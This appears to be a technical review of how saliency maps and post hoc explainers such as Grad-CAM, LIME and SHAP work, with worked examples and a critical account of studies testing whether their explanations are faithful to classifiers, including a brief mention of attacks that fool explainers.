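# Saliency Maps and Black-Box Explainers: Whether They Help People and Whether They Can Be Deceived

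## What saliency maps and black-box explainers do

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a score for each of several classes ("lighthouse", "cat", "will repay"). A large neural network computes those scores in millions of small arithmetic steps, and reading through them reveals very little about why a particular photograph was classified as a lighthouse. Explanation methods are meant to give a shorter answer, usually in the form of attributions. An attribution is a number that represents how much one input feature contributed to one output. For an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and software can display the numbers over the picture as a saliency map, which is bright where they are high. A method that produces attributions for an already trained model is an explainer, also called a "post hoc" method in the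 literature.

According to *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026), most practical applications in computer vision and language processing still rely on feature attribution, especially saliency maps, while SHAP and LIME, two explainers that this section describes in detail, are common where access to the model is limited.

A saliency map carries less information than it seems to. Müller (2024) points out in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that it can show where the relevant pixels are in the image but not what the model does with them. If the map for "lighthouse" is bright over the tower, the model could be using the tower's shape, its stripes or its contrast with the sky, and the map looks the same in each case.

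### Gradients and perturbations

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sorts explainers into two broad families: gradient-based methods, which use calculus on the model's internals, and perturbation-based methods, which change the input and measure how the output changes.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known gradient method for images. It was designed for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. Such a network turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and roughly records where in the picture the pattern occurred. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer and computes a gradient for every cell, which is how fast the score for the chosen class would rise if that cell's value went up a little. It averages the gradients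 over each feature map to get a single weight for that map. It then adds the maps together using those weights, sets negative totals to zero so that only evidence for the class remains, and stretches the result to the size of the picture.

Grad-CAM's map is coarse, a 14 by 14 grid in the VGG and AlexNet networks of that period, but it is specific to a class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat and the "dog" map highlights the dog. Computing a map takes only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. However, whoever runs Grad-CAM needs the model's components and gradients, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes, and outsiders seldom have them.

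Perturbation methods need only black-box access, meaning that one can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but cannot see its code or weights. The simplest version covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score fell. Covering one patch at a time is a poor design because it can miss features that matter. If either headlight is enough for the classifier to return "car", covering just one doesn't change the score, so both get an attribution of zero. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem by changing many features at once and then working out each feature's share of the effect.

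### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated function may be nearly linear close to a single point, so LIME approximates it there with a simple linear model, called a surrogate.

For an image, LIME first divides the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. It then makes thousands of copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, runs each copy through the classifier, and records the score. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off, so copies with fewer patches missing count for more. Finally, LIME picks a limited number of patches that predict the score well and fits a linear model to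 them by weighted least squares. The coefficients of this model are the attributions. For text, LIME follows the same procedure but deletes words instead of greying out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on Inception, an image network from Google. For one photograph, the network's top three classes were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, and LIME's explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard as the source of the mistake. Each explanation took about ten minutes on 2016 hardware.

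They also acknowledged two limits of the method. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", a set of present or absent patches cannot express that, because the tone is in all of them. If the model is highly nonlinear even very close to the input, there may be no faithful linear summary.

### One objective for two explainers

SHAP came a year later, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who showed that LIME and several other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form: a constant plus one number per feature. The version of SHAP that needs only black-box access is called Kernel SHAP, and it solves the same kind of fitting problem as LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, write the shared problem for an input x as follows, here with the letter z for an altered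 copy of x:

minimise over g in G:  Σ ( f(z) − g(z) )² · π(z) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model and g is the linear surrogate, chosen from G, the set of all linear models. The sum runs over all the altered copies z. For each copy, f(z) − g(z) is the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, and squaring it penalises large gaps disproportionately. The function π describes the neighbourhood of x, and Carmichael and Scheirer use it both to generate the copies and to weight each one. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, which favours surrogates with few non-zero coefficients.

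LIME and SHAP differ in π and Ω. LIME's choices are rules of thumb. Kernel SHAP sets the penalty to zero and takes its weights from game theory:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

where M is the number of features and |z| is the number left at their original values. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25 and a copy that keeps two gets 0.125. So SHAP gives a nearly empty input as much weight as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily as the copy moves away from the original. For the completely empty and completely full copies the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at those two points.

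### A Shapley value by hand

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a sum that several players earn together. Each player gets the average of what they add when they join the team, taken over every order in which the players could join. In SHAP, the players are features and the sum is the model's output. A feature that has not yet joined takes a stand-in value from a baseline.

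Take a model with two features, f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). There are four possible teams, or coalitions:

| Features present | Input sent to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | 2 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 3 |

If x₁ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and x₂ then raises it from 2 to 3. If x₂ joins first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 3. The average for x₁ is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, and for x₂ it is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The two attributions sum to 3, the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. The product term x₁x₂ contributes 1 to the output, which is split equally between the two features because the term depends on both.

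The weighted regression gives the same answer. Kernel SHAP must match the model at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its constant is 0 and its two coefficients sum to 3. Under these constraints, coefficients of 2.5 and 0.5 best fit the outputs 2 and 0 at the two remaining points. The surrogate is off by 0.5 at each of those points because no linear model can reproduce a product.

LIME's kind of weighting gives a different result. If the weight halves for each feature switched off and there is no complexity penalty, the best fit to the same four outputs has coefficients of about 2.67 and 0.67 and a constant of −0.44. These add up to 2.89 at the input where the model returns 3. Lundberg and Lee made this mismatch a main argument for SHAP. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the attributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution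 never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution.

The theorem is correct, but it does not define "absent". If the baseline in the example is changed to (0, 1), x₁ receives all 3 and x₂ receives nothing, even though the model and input are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that attributions have meaning only relative to assumptions like this one, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

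With more than a handful of features, LIME and SHAP both rely on random samples, so a second run on the same model and input gives slightly different numbers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran both on a random forest trained on US census data and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than SHAP. The raw figures in that experiment were not comparable, because a SHAP value was a share of a probability and a LIME coefficient was a slope.

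### Inputs that never occur

The explainer had to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1) to fill in the table above. Suppose x₁ records whether a patient is in hospital and x₂ records whether the patient has a bed number on a ward. The two always agree in the hospital's records, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) never appear, in training or afterwards. Inputs that an explainer creates and that don't resemble real data are called off-distribution queries.

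Inputs that no real patient could produce matter because training doesn't constrain a model's outputs on them. Compare f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ with a second model, f = 3x₂. The two give identical outputs, 0 or 3, on every real patient. But SHAP with the (0, 0) baseline gives attributions of 2.5 and 0.5 for the first model and 0 and 3 for the second. This difference comes entirely from the impossible inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (the "manifold" is the region where real data lie) and regard the problem as a case of garbage in, garbage out.

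Their remedy is to fill in the absent features only with values that could occur with the present ones. If half the patients are in hospital, each feature determines the other, and both get 0.75 under either model. But estimating which values occur together is hard with many features, and a feature that the model's formula ignores can still receive credit because it is correlated with one the formula uses. Patel cites earlier work that frames the choice as being true to the model or true to the data, and argues that neither is right for every purpose. That seems fair, because someone debugging the formula and someone asking what information drives decisions need different numbers.

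Most of the inputs an explainer generates can be unrealistic, though the share depends on the data. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical columns of the same census data and counted the rows that broke a physical limit, for instance by having a negative capital gain or a working week of more than 168 hours. About 73% of rows did, and noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better. Much of this probably comes from two columns, capital gain and capital loss, which are zero for most people. Symmetric noise pushes each below zero about half the time, so only about one row in four has neither value negative. Noise would produce fewer impossible rows in a dataset of heights and weights.

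The damage is visible in images and text. Frye and colleagues show a handwritten digit with its missing pixels filled in from other digits, and the results look like static. Deleting words at random leaves broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) treats this as the main weakness of perturbing text and proposes having a language model write fluent replacements.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, plotted LIME's altered copies against the real records in COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Even after they reduced the columns to two dimensions, the copies appeared in visibly different places from the real records. Because of this difference, a program can also tell them apart, which makes a scaffolding attack possible, in which a model uses a different, harmless rule to answer an explainer's artificial queries.

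### Fidelity, usefulness and deception

Whether an explanation is any good is really several questions, and evidence on one of them often gets used to answer another.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. It is separate from whether the model is right, since, as Burger observes, a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target's errors. Usefulness is the measured gain in a person's performance on a task when they see the explanation. Robustness to deception is how well an explainer resists a model owner's attempts to make it produce a false account. An explainer could score well on fidelity for many honest models and still be deceived, because a dishonest owner can design a model to exploit the way the explainer works.

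*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) argues that an explanation's usefulness to people doesn't matter if the explanation is unfaithful to the model. This is hard to dispute for anyone judging the model, such as an auditor (an outside party that checks how a model uses its inputs). It is less obvious for a radiologist who only wants help finding the tumour. A map that misrepresents the network but happens to highlight the right spot could still help the radiologist, though nobody should count on it. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a perfectly faithful map may not help someone who needs to know how the model interpreted the bright region. Müller's review of 68 user studies found mixed results.

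Researchers can test explanations in three ways, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out in a scheme that the field still uses:

- Real users on real tasks: doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation. This is the most direct evidence of usefulness and the most expensive to get. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding yardstick, namely how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.
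- Real users on simplified tasks: lay people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Such studies are cheaper and can have many more participants, but someone has to argue that the simple task resembles the real one.
- No users: a computer scores the explanation by some formula, an automated metric. This costs almost nothing and runs on thousands of explanations at once.

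Doshi-Velez and Kim thought automated metrics most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of explanation. Much of the field used them without that validation, and Müller reports that they typically diverge from the results of studies in which people have to work with the maps. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help anyone. Participants cannot see what a model computes, so their success or satisfaction is poor evidence of an explanation's fidelity to the model. Comparing the attributions with a model whose inner workings the researcher already knows is a better test of fidelity.

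## Whether explanations match the model: tests with a known right answer

Checking whether an explanation is correct requires knowing how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, contributed to the model's output. Nobody knows this for a large neural network, so researchers have mostly measured other things that they hope indicate how well the explanation matches the model.

In many tests, researchers delete the features with the highest attributions and check that the model's output drops. But the altered input may be so unlike the training data that the output drops for that reason rather than because the features are missing. In other tests, researchers compare the saliency map with regions that people have outlined as important. This favours maps that look sensible to people, so if a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on, an accurate map of that network scores badly.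 Researchers also plant an obvious clue in the training data and expect the explainer to identify it, but the model may not use that clue.

Carmichael and Scheirer, in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021, revised 2023), ran explainers on models whose formulas they knew.

### True contributions in an additive model

Their models are additive, meaning that the output is a sum of separate pieces:

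F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)

Each piece of the sum depends only on its own subset of the features and can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it can't itself be split into a sum. A piece that depends on one feature is a main effect, and a piece that depends on several is an interaction effect. A piece's contribution is its value on a given input, and the list of contributions is the right answer for that input.

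For F = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ and the input (1, 2, 3), the main effect of x₁ contributes 1 and the interaction of x₂ and x₃ contributes 2 · 2 · 3 = 12, so the output is 13.

Explainers don't directly return each feature's contribution to the model's output, and Carmichael and Scheirer fault earlier tests for ignoring that. Some tests, for example, treated the gradient as the correct answer. An effect of x² at x = −3 contributes 9 to the output, but its gradient is −6, so an explainer that returned the correct contribution would appear to have the wrong sign. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore convert each explainer's output before comparing it with the true effects. LIME fits its coefficients to standardised data, so they divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation and multiply it by the feature's value. SHAP's attributions are relative to the model's average output, so they add back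 the average of each true effect.

### MatchEffects

LIME and SHAP return one number per feature, but the right answer has a single number for x₂ and x₃ together, so the two still can't be matched one to one. An algorithm called MatchEffects finds the smallest groups that allow a fair comparison.

MatchEffects draws a bipartite graph, which has two columns of points and lines only between the columns. The left column has a point for every effect in the model, here {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, and the right column has one for every effect in the explanation, here {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₃}. The algorithm draws a line between two points in different columns whenever they share a feature, and then collects the connected components, which are sets of points linked by lines, directly or through other points. In the example, one component joins {x₁} to {x₁}, and the other joins {x₂, x₃} to {x₂} and {x₃}. Within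 each component, the algorithm adds up the contributions on each side.

Suppose an explainer returns contributions of 1.5, 5 and 6, already converted to the right scale. Adding the last two as a group gives (1.5, 11), while the true contributions are (1, 12). Carmichael and Scheirer measure the gap in two ways. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows from the origin. It ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions, and here it is about 0.001.

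Some other explanations of the same output show what these scores miss:

| Attributions for x₁, x₂, x₃ | After grouping | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 5, 6 | (1.5, 11) | 1.12 | 0.001 |
| 10, 60, 60 | (10, 120) | 108 | 0 |
| −0.12, 6, 6 | (−0.12, 12) | 1.12 | 0.004 |
| 1.5, 100, −89 | (1.5, 11) | 1.12 | 0.001 |
| 12, 0.5, 0.5 | (12, 1) | 15.6 | 0.83 |

Cosine distance ignores size, so attributions ten times too large get a perfect score. It also changes little when the error is in a small effect beside a large one, which is why a 50% error on x₁ barely affects the score in the first row. Euclidean distance does reflect size, but it depends on the units of the output, and it gives the same 1.12 to an explanation with the wrong sign for x₁. Neither distance depends on how an explainer divides credit within a group, so attributions of 100 and −89 for x₂ and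 x₃ score the same as 5 and 6.

That last gap is deliberate, since the formula doesn't determine how to split a product. But an explainer that lumped all the features together could match the total perfectly and explain nothing, so Carmichael and Scheirer add a second score for the quality of the matching. For every line in the graph, they divide the number of features its two points share by the number that appear in either. They average this over the lines in each component and then over the components. In the example, the component for x₁ scores 1 and the other scores 0.5, so the average is 0.75.

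### Two thousand formulas

Besides LIME and Kernel SHAP, the experiments covered three other explainers:

- PDP (partial dependence plots) sets a feature to a given value in every record of the dataset and averages the model's outputs.
- MAPLE uses a random forest to decide which records count as neighbours of the input, then fits a linear model to them.
- SHAPR is a version of SHAP that fills in absent features with values that could plausibly occur alongside the present ones.

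Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas, such as x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. Each formula had between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of which had no effect on the output, and the interactions joined two or three features. The feature values were independent random numbers between −1 and 1. All the explainers ran on their default settings, apart from a few changes that stopped them from leaving features out.

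SHAP's explanations were the closest to the correct ones on both distance measures. Every explainer's error grew when the formulas had more features, more interactions, or interactions among three features instead of two. Whether LIME or MAPLE ranked higher depended on the distance measure. SHAPR, the more elaborate method, did much worse than plain SHAP on interactions, which surprised the authors.

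Each explainer's average covers only the formulas it managed to explain, which were 91% for SHAP, 82% for PDP, 80% for MAPLE, 40% for SHAPR and 39% for LIME. MAPLE and SHAPR failed when they ran out of memory or exceeded a two-week time limit. LIME mostly failed because it altered an input in a way the formula couldn't handle, such as by making it take the logarithm of a negative number. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features rose because it finished only the simpler of the large formulas. SHAP's lead is probably larger than it looks, because its average includes many formulas that LIME never finished.

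Carmichael and Scheirer think these failures should count against LIME. That is debatable, because a neural network returns some number for any input, so LIME would have finished on one. But off-distribution queries cause the same problem with any model. With a network, LIME returns an attribution that nobody has reason to question, instead of the error message it gives with a formula.

### Four real datasets

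The second set of experiments used models trained on four real datasets. Boston contains house prices, COMPAS contains records of Florida defendants, and FICO contains applications for home-equity credit. MNIST contains handwritten digits, which Carmichael and Scheirer shrank to 12 by 10 pixels and limited to 0, 1, 5 and 8. On each of the first three datasets, they trained a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves, and a neural network (NN), which adds up the outputs of small separate networks. On MNIST they used a small convolutional network (CNN) whose filters join pixels in pairs. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explanations and the truth.

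| Dataset and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, NN | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, NN | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, NN | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

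(SHAPR has no figures for COMPAS and FICO because the software didn't handle categorical features.)

SHAP does far better than the other explainers in every comparison. LIME's 0.949 on the FICO GAM is roughly what unrelated numbers would get. Averages can also look better than the individual cases. In their worst MNIST explanations, all five explainers, including SHAP, gave some contributions the wrong sign.

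One column in the Boston data is a function of the share of Black residents in each town. The neural network used this column to predict prices, which an auditor would want to know, and nobody had designed the network to hide anything. SHAP recovered the column's effect closely, SHAPR's estimate was very noisy, LIME got only the average level of the effect, and MAPLE missed it altogether.

Carmichael and Scheirer also asked whether explainers that predict well explain well. The attributions should add up to the model's output, so one can score an explainer as though it were a predictor. The last row of the earlier table shows why this could mislead: attributions of 12, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to exactly 13, and they give nearly all the credit to the wrong feature. In the experiments, the rank correlation between predicting well and explaining well ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 over the seven models.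 Four of the seven values were 0.8 or higher. So accurate explainers were usually the more faithful ones too, but with correlations of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.41 on the other three models, accuracy is no guarantee. (The 2021 version describes the same figures as correlations with cosine distance, which would make the best predictors the worst explainers. The 2023 wording, with similarity in place of distance, fits SHAP's results much better.)

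### From additive models to ordinary networks

Ordinary neural networks contain more interactions between features than these test models, and those interactions involve more features. Carmichael and Scheirer infer that an explainer that does badly on additive models "should not be expected to perform well" on black boxes, but it is unclear how far that inference holds.

Errors on the synthetic formulas grew with interactions, but the results on real data were less consistent. On all three datasets, PDP, LIME and MAPLE had larger errors on the GAMs than on the neural networks, so the simpler kind of model was not reliably easier to explain.

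The conversion to a common scale may also account for part of LIME's error. For a single effect x² at x = 3, the best straight line close to that point has slope 6 and intercept −9. Slope times value gives 18, twice the true contribution of 9. Adding the intercept would correct the total, but with several features there is no obvious way to divide it among them, and the conversion leaves it out. The test would then count an error even though LIME had described the model's local behaviour correctly. SHAPR's problem is that its attributions follow the data, while the test checks whether they are true to the model.

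The test's design gives SHAP an advantage. With a baseline of zeros, the exact Shapley values for the running example are 1, 6 and 6, which group into the correct answer, (1, 12). For any additive model, the Shapley values in a group add up to the group's output minus its average output over the baseline data, and the test adds that average back. Exact Shapley values would therefore get a perfect score however complicated the interactions were. SHAP's errors in these experiments presumably come from its random sampling and its use of a 100-point summary of the data.

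This matters most for deep networks. In most of them every feature interacts with every other, so MatchEffects would put all the features in one group and compare one total with another, and SHAP would pass automatically. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that the evaluation would be "inconsequential" for such a model. Their matching score would reveal the problem, since a network that joined all 120 pixels of a shrunken digit in one effect would score 1/120. Their 2021 version also states that the test can identify poor explainers but can't prove that one is faithful for all models.

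LIME, PDP and MAPLE did so badly on models simple enough to check that the test is good evidence against relying on them at their default settings. It is much weaker evidence in favour of SHAP on a deep network, because it doesn't measure how credit is divided among interacting pixels, which is what someone reading a saliency map wants to know.

### Heat maps in prototype networks

One response to these problems is to build a network whose workings are the explanation, instead of trying to explain a finished black box. Prototype networks are the best-known attempt for images. The original, ProtoPNet (2019), classifies a bird by how closely parts of the photograph resemble parts of training photographs, and its explanations take the form "this looks like that".

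A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a small grid, with a list of numbers in each cell. A prototype is another list of numbers of the same length. The network compares each prototype with every cell and keeps the best similarity score. For each species, it then adds up these scores using learned weights, and it predicts the species with the highest total. During training, the software replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype comes from a real image.

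To show which part of a photograph matched a prototype, ProtoPNet takes the grid of similarity scores for that prototype, stretches it smoothly to the size of the photograph, and draws a box around the top 5% of the resulting heat map. The box might enclose a beak, but Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the network did not compare the beak.

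The argument depends on the receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect a given cell. The network's design determines the receptive field, so part of the right answer is known even for a model with no readable formula. In most of the networks researchers had used for this purpose, the average receptive field was 100% of the image, so every cell in the grid depended on every pixel. The lowest figure was about 70%. A high score in one cell therefore means that the whole photograph, processed in a certain way, resembled the prototype, which doesn't justify drawing a box around 5% of it.

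The position of the box is also doubtful. Stretching the grid assumes that the top-left cell describes the top left of the photograph. If a layer inside the network swapped rows and columns, the classifications could stay the same, but the heat map would point to the wrong corner. The smooth stretching also makes the map look far more detailed than the few scores behind it.

Carmichael and colleagues corrected the map by writing an algorithm that computes the exact receptive field of every cell. It starts from a blank heat map and gives every pixel in a cell's field that cell's similarity score, keeping the higher score where fields overlap. When each cell's receptive field covers the whole image, the corrected map is one flat colour, so they also cut the network off at an earlier layer, where each cell depends on fewer pixels. They call the result PixPNet.

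They tested both kinds of map on photographs of 200 bird species. They started with an image of random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the order the heat map ranked them, highest first. They then counted the pixels needed to bring the prototype's similarity score back to its original value, with fewer pixels indicating a better map.

| Network and cut-off layer | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, corrected map | Pixels needed, stretched map |
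|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The corrected maps clearly perform better, although the half-restored images are off-distribution, a weakness shared by other deletion tests. The claim that PixPNet doesn't sacrifice accuracy needs qualification. ProtoPNet reached 80.2% on photographs already cropped to the bird. PixPNet matches that when the receptive field covers 70% of the image, which is too large an area to represent a part of a bird. Its most accurate version, at 81.8%, has an average receptive field of 100%, the same defect the paper identifies in earlier networks. When the field is small enough to cover something like a head or a wing, accuracy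 drops by about five percentage points. However, the comparison somewhat favors the older networks, because the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors let test-set accuracy influence training.

Even a corrected map shows only which pixels could have mattered, and it can't rank the pixels inside one receptive field. It also doesn't show whether people make better decisions with prototype networks, and earlier studies of that question were not encouraging.

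### Turning a prototype back into a picture

Another difficulty with "this looks like that" is knowing what "this" stands for. As with the bright tower on the lighthouse map, a prototype taken from a photograph of a blue jay could stand for the bird's colour, shape or feather texture. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues tried to solve this in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024) with ProtoFlow, a network that runs in both directions.

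ProtoFlow builds on a normalizing flow, a network made entirely of reversible steps. The flow turns an image into a list of numbers, and reversing the steps turns any such list back into an image, with no approximation. Each prototype is a cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution) instead of a single point. To classify an image, ProtoFlow computes how probable the image's list of numbers is under each class's clouds. Drawing points from a prototype's cloud and running the network backwards produces images that show what the prototype stands for.

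ProtoFlow classified 91.5% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, compared with 84.9% for ProtoPNet. Its accuracy was only 53.6% on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of pet breeds, and the available flow networks couldn't process larger images.

Carmichael and colleagues trained ProtoFlow with and without a term in the objective that rewards consistent answers on slightly altered copies of an image. With the term, the centre of a prototype's cloud decoded to a recognisable animal, but other points drawn from the same cloud decoded to noise. Without it, the centres were blurry and the other points decoded to good images. A researcher who looked only at the centres would have picked the wrong model as the more intelligible one. Many of the prototypes were also redundant. Discarding 90% of them lowered the accuracy of a model for 100 classes by less than 0.2 percentage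 points.

Reversibility does not show where in the image the match occurred, though, because ProtoFlow's receptive field is the full image. To make heat maps, its designers paste one patch of the photograph at a time onto the average of all the training images and compute how probable the result is under the prototype. They describe this as an approximate, post hoc method, like ProtoPNet's.

### Maps that don't change when the model does

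An ordinary image classifier has no formula to check a map against and usually no small receptive field, but a test can still show that a map is unfaithful. If someone wrecks the model and the map stays the same, the map can't have been describing the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can memorise its training set, but it learns nothing about how images relate to labels and does no better than chance on new images. A map that depends on what the network learned should look different for the two networks.

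The networks were convolutional image classifiers of the time, including Inception v3 and some simpler ones for small images. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed a good deal in both tests, so those methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. It computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through the layers, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM together, also failed.

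The attractive saliency maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird" even when the network can't recognize birds.

Some methods fell between passing and failing. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product is zero whatever the gradient is, and even random gradients produce a map shaped roughly like the digit. Randomizing the top layers was enough to make the signs of the attributions random, but a person looking at the map might not notice.

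Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised several objections to using these tests to rank methods. A map of pure random noise scores very well because it doesn't resemble the map made before randomisation. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may explain some of their good scores. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer on top can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, whose shortcut connections carry signals around each layer, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. The map should then stay similar too, but the test would count that as a fault.

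They also ran a deletion test, in which they covered regions with a blurred copy of the image, and the ranking was nearly reversed. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, possibly because almost any competent classifier relies on the outlines of the main object. A map of outlines would then find important pixels without reflecting anything particular to the network.

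These objections cast more doubt on passes than on failures. Noise can pass, so a pass shows very little. But the argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply to a map that survives randomisation of the entire network, as Guided Backpropagation's did. The tests therefore seem useful for rejecting methods but not for certifying them. Researchers still use them to certify methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The maps changed greatly after randomisation, and the paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is a stronger conclusion than the test can support.

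### Equal predictions, different maps

People often use saliency maps to learn about a task rather than about one network. If a network predicts which scans show disease, they hope its map will reveal the signs of the disease. For this to work, equally good networks should produce broadly similar maps.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. The researchers took six image networks of different designs, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small add-on for each to predict the average rating. They trained each add-on ten times from different random starting points, then made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks small squares around each pixel.

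Within one design, the ten Grad-CAM maps of an image were very similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. This similarity is less surprising because the ten versions used the same network to extract visual features and differed only in their add-ons. Between designs, agreement was moderate with Grad-CAM, low with LIME and close to zero with pixel masking. The Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 networks gave different maps even though they predicted the ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.62 and 0.63).

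The maps may still be faithful, because two networks can reach the same prediction from different evidence, and accurate maps of them would then differ. The researchers make this point, and they didn't run sanity checks on the individual networks. But since the maps disagree, one network's map can't be read as a guide to what people notice in an image or to what makes the prediction possible.

A smaller result in the same study bears more directly on fidelity. The researchers averaged the predictions of all 60 trained versions, which gave better predictions than any single network, and explained this combined model in two ways. LIME's surrogate reproduced the combined model's outputs fairly well, accounting for 60 to 70% of their variation. But its maps correlated only at 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by masking pixels directly. Since both methods explained the same model, the disagreement can't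 be due to different models using different evidence. Either at least one method misdescribed the model, or the two measured different things under the same name. As with Carmichael and Scheirer's formulas, a surrogate can predict reasonably well without settling which features the model's outputs depend on.

The study established statistically, without heat maps, that two of the networks were tracking image quality rather than authenticity. Images that people rated as authentic also tended to get high ratings for technical quality. After the researchers controlled for quality, the predictions of VGG16 and VGG19 had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03). The heat maps for these two networks looked different from those of the other four, but nothing in them indicated that image quality was the reason.

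## Whether saliency maps help people predict a model's output

A saliency map can accurately reflect the model without helping the person looking at it. One way to test whether maps help is to have people predict the model's output, which researchers call forward simulation, or simulatability. Participants first study some images and the model's outputs for them, and half the participants also see saliency maps. Everyone then predicts the model's output on new images. If those who saw maps do better, they learned something about the model from them. This is an AI-focused task because people judge the model rather than the image.

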